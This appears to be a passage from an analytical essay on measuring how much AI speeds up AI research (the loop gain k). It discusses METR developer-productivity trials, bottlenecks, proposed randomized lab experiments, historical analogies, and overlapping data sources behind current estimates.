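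Developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%. The slowdown applies to early-2025 tools and to people who already knew their code very well, so it is weak evidence about how useful AI is now. But the developers misjudged how AI affected their speed, which is a reason to distrust the surveys behind current estimates of k.

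METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, AI reduced the time per task by 18% (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase). For the 47 new developers, the reduction was 4% (confidence interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase).

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and people who ran several agents at once found it hard to report how long each task took.

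Such choices probably hide much of the benefit. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's work and 80% on the other half. The average saving is 45%, but a developer who submits only the first kind of task will appear to save 10%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* finds speedups of 5% to 25%, depending on the context. Reweighting the data with assumptions that deliberately favour large gains raises the overall speedup from 6% to 20%, but it cannot recover data on tasks that nobody submitted.

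METR is considering running shorter trials with higher pay, setting fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. The last design would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but would make the most enthusiastic AI users even less likely to join.

For estimating the loop gain, the change between trials is more useful than either result. A developer who goes from taking 19% more time to taking 18% less becomes 1.45 times as productive. At the recent pace of 14 index points a year, the best models gained roughly 8 points between the two trials, so each point raised productivity by a little under 5%. With ρ = 1, k reaches 1 when each point raises productivity by about 15%. But the error ranges include anything from almost no improvement to a doubling, and the true figure could be higher still because of the missing tasks.

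### From faster tasks to faster research

Completing tasks faster does not speed up research by the same amount, even when experiments don't have to wait for chips. If coding takes half of a researcher's week and AI doubles the speed of coding, the same work takes three-quarters of a week, so research speeds up by only a third.

A reader's comment on Kwa's note shows how to test for such limits with existing data. Suppose coding took half of the working week, and each piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work to be useful. Even if coding took no time, useful code could only double, because people would run out of time for the other work. The eightfold rise in code that Anthropic reported would then mean either that most of the extra code was of little use, or that more code can partly replace other work.

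OpenAI draws a similar distinction. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title, reported that researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. OpenAI expected overall progress to increase by less than these gains, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks.

### Changing the inputs on purpose

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued that experiments would do more to settle the debate than further analysis of existing data. They proposed giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing the improvements each one found. Other experiments would test whether improvements found in small training runs also work in large ones, and measure how much progress comes from better data. They acknowledged that testing an algorithm at the scale of the best models requires enough computing power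 to train one, which is a serious limit.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying staff as well as computing power. This would be expensive, so they propose using AI agents in place of some of the people, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. If managers expected 1.2 times the progress from doubling either one alone and 1.8 times from doubling both, their answers would imply that staff and computing power are complements, because two independent gains of 1.2 would multiply to only 1.44. In that case, a large influx of AI researchers would soon run short of chips.

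An experiment could measure the most uncertain link by giving teams different AI models. Suppose a laboratory has two models five index points apart. Some teams would get the older model, others the newer one, and a third group the older model with twice the staff and computing power. The third group's resources are doubled because the 15% threshold compounds to about a doubling of research effort over five points. If the teams with the newer model improved algorithms at least as fast as the third group, k would be above 1, provided that ρ is 1 and the index still follows computing power as before.

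Freezing outside inputs would require fewer assumptions. Epidemiologists learn about transmission from clusters that begin with one imported case and receive no others. An AI laboratory could similarly stop adding staff and chips and see whether progress fades.

Suppose it sets up 20 separate research groups, each with the same staff, chips, training code and AI model. Chance assigns them to two conditions for a year:

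- **Fixed model.** Ten groups keep the original AI model as their assistant.
- **Feedback.** Ten groups replace their assistant every three months with a model that includes their own improvements. They use the same amount of computing power to train each one.

The outcome is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency in each quarter, which an independent team measures at several model sizes. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that every group starts at threefold growth a year and that β = 0.6. They leave out the three-month delay.

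| Condition | Yearly growth at the end of the experiment |
|---|---|
| Fixed model | 1.9 times |
| Feedback, k = 0.5 | 2.3 times |
| Feedback, k = 1 | 3.0 times |
| Feedback, k = 1.5 | 5.1 times |

A growth rate that rises during the year in the feedback groups indicates that k is above 1. If these groups only progress faster than the fixed-model groups, better AI helps research, but k could still be well below 1. The fixed-model groups show how quickly growing difficulty slows research, which researchers need to know to calculate k when growth falls in both conditions.

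The experiment would be hard to carry out because small groups would improve efficiency much more slowly than a whole laboratory, and slower improvement makes the difference between the conditions smaller. If every group started by improving efficiency at 30% a year, the final rates would be 25% with a fixed model, 30% with k = 1 and 33% with k = 1.5. Ordinary variation between groups could easily hide differences of this size.

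Small groups also couldn't train an assistant as capable as the best current models. A weak assistant adds little to research, so the experiment could give a low k even if the laboratory's real feedback loop is much stronger. Using the best models would require a large share of the company's chips. It would also mean deliberately running a process that might accelerate, so the laboratory would need a rule for stopping it.

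Ideas could also leak between groups. A method that researchers in one condition read about and somebody else discovered is like an imported case in an epidemic. Banning outside ideas completely would be unrealistic, but the laboratory could record them and repeat the analysis without the improvements that depended on them.

### Earlier technologies and simulated futures

Ice ages help climate scientists estimate feedback because the same physics applied under a different forcing. No earlier technology had a feedback loop quite like AI's, but some can provide evidence about parts of it.

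Computer chips are the closest comparison to AI, since old chips help engineers design new ones. Agriculture has a weaker loop but a long record of research. In both industries, according to a study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, a 1% rise in the level of technology increases the speed of further improvement by well under 1%. If AI algorithms behave the same way, existing discoveries alone would not speed up new ones enough to sustain acceleration, and AI would have to make up the difference by adding to research labour.

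These industries provide no evidence about that last step. A faster chip shortens the time an engineer waits for a simulation, but the engineer still does the design. AI may take over the design too. Earlier estimates of ρ also vary widely, from about 0.25 for the whole US economy to 1.4 for computer vision, so the choice of comparison alone can change k more than fivefold.

Collections of models are also less useful for AI than for the climate. Climate models differ on clouds, but they all build on known laws of radiation and fluid motion. Many models of AI growth start from the Jones equation, which describes a pattern in economic data rather than a law of nature. Jones developed it for economies that grow by a few per cent a year, but automated research could multiply research labour many times over. If the equation fails under those conditions, every model that uses it will be wrong in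 a similar way, so agreement between them would be weak evidence.

Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone knows the right formula for how people, AI and experiments combine, because the formula depends on how AI systems differ from human researchers. They prefer to measure directly how research responds to better AI.

Simulations can still help test methods. Epidemiologists checked their estimators on simulated outbreaks with a known reproduction number. AI researchers could simulate a laboratory with a known k, generate the staff surveys and spending figures it would publish, and check whether a method recovers k from them. This would catch errors such as counting AI's contribution twice, but not mistakes in the simulation's assumptions.

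### Which estimates are independent

Sherwood and colleagues' three lines of climate evidence had different main weaknesses, but many of the AI estimates rely on the same few sources.

| Shared source | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index or a company's own version | Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, METR's assessment of Anthropic, OpenAI's report on its research |
| Staff numbers that Whitfill and Wu collected | Their estimates of whether labour can replace computing power, Cunningham and colleagues' growth rate for staff |
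| Past progress in computer vision | Erdil and colleagues' value of ρ, Forethought's probability of acceleration |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | METR's own conclusions, the AI Futures Project's revised forecast |

Some of these sources also share authors. Parker Whitfill, for example, co-wrote the study of computing bottlenecks, the 2025 proposal for experiments and the calibration of k. The overlap doesn't make the work less reliable, but an assumption that he and his co-authors share could affect all three.

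A shared source of error can remove most of the benefit of a second estimate. Suppose two estimates of k are each uncertain by a factor of 1.65 (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). If their errors are independent, averaging them reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 1.42. If about two-thirds of the variance comes from a source they share, averaging reduces the uncertainty only to a factor of 1.57.

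Combining company accounts with randomised trials would be better. Accounts can give the share of research spending that goes to AI labour, but not how much a better model helps. Trials can measure that, but it is hard to make them representative of a laboratory's normal work. If the two methods led to similar estimates of how much research effort responds to capability, the agreement would be unlikely to come from a shared error.

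### Whether a measured loop gain would last

Climate scientists have to correct feedback estimates based on past warming because the geographical pattern of warming is likely to change. AI's contribution to research will change as well. A trial in 2026 might mostly measure faster coding, whereas the gains from the next model could depend on how well it chooses experiments.

The loop gain could fall below 1 once the tasks that AI speeds up take almost no time, ending the temporary acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. The gain could also rise suddenly. Chan and colleagues describe a laboratory where AI does almost everything except set the research direction. The metrics would show extensive automation there, but progress would barely accelerate. Automating that last task could then speed up research dramatically with very little change in the metrics. Most of the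 14 metrics also measure automation that has already happened, so any warning could come late.

A one-year experiment has the same problem, since its AI models may be out of date before the results are ready. Shorter trials with each new model would provide less evidence about how progress compounds, but they could show whether the response of research effort is rising from one model to the next and which tasks still depend on people.
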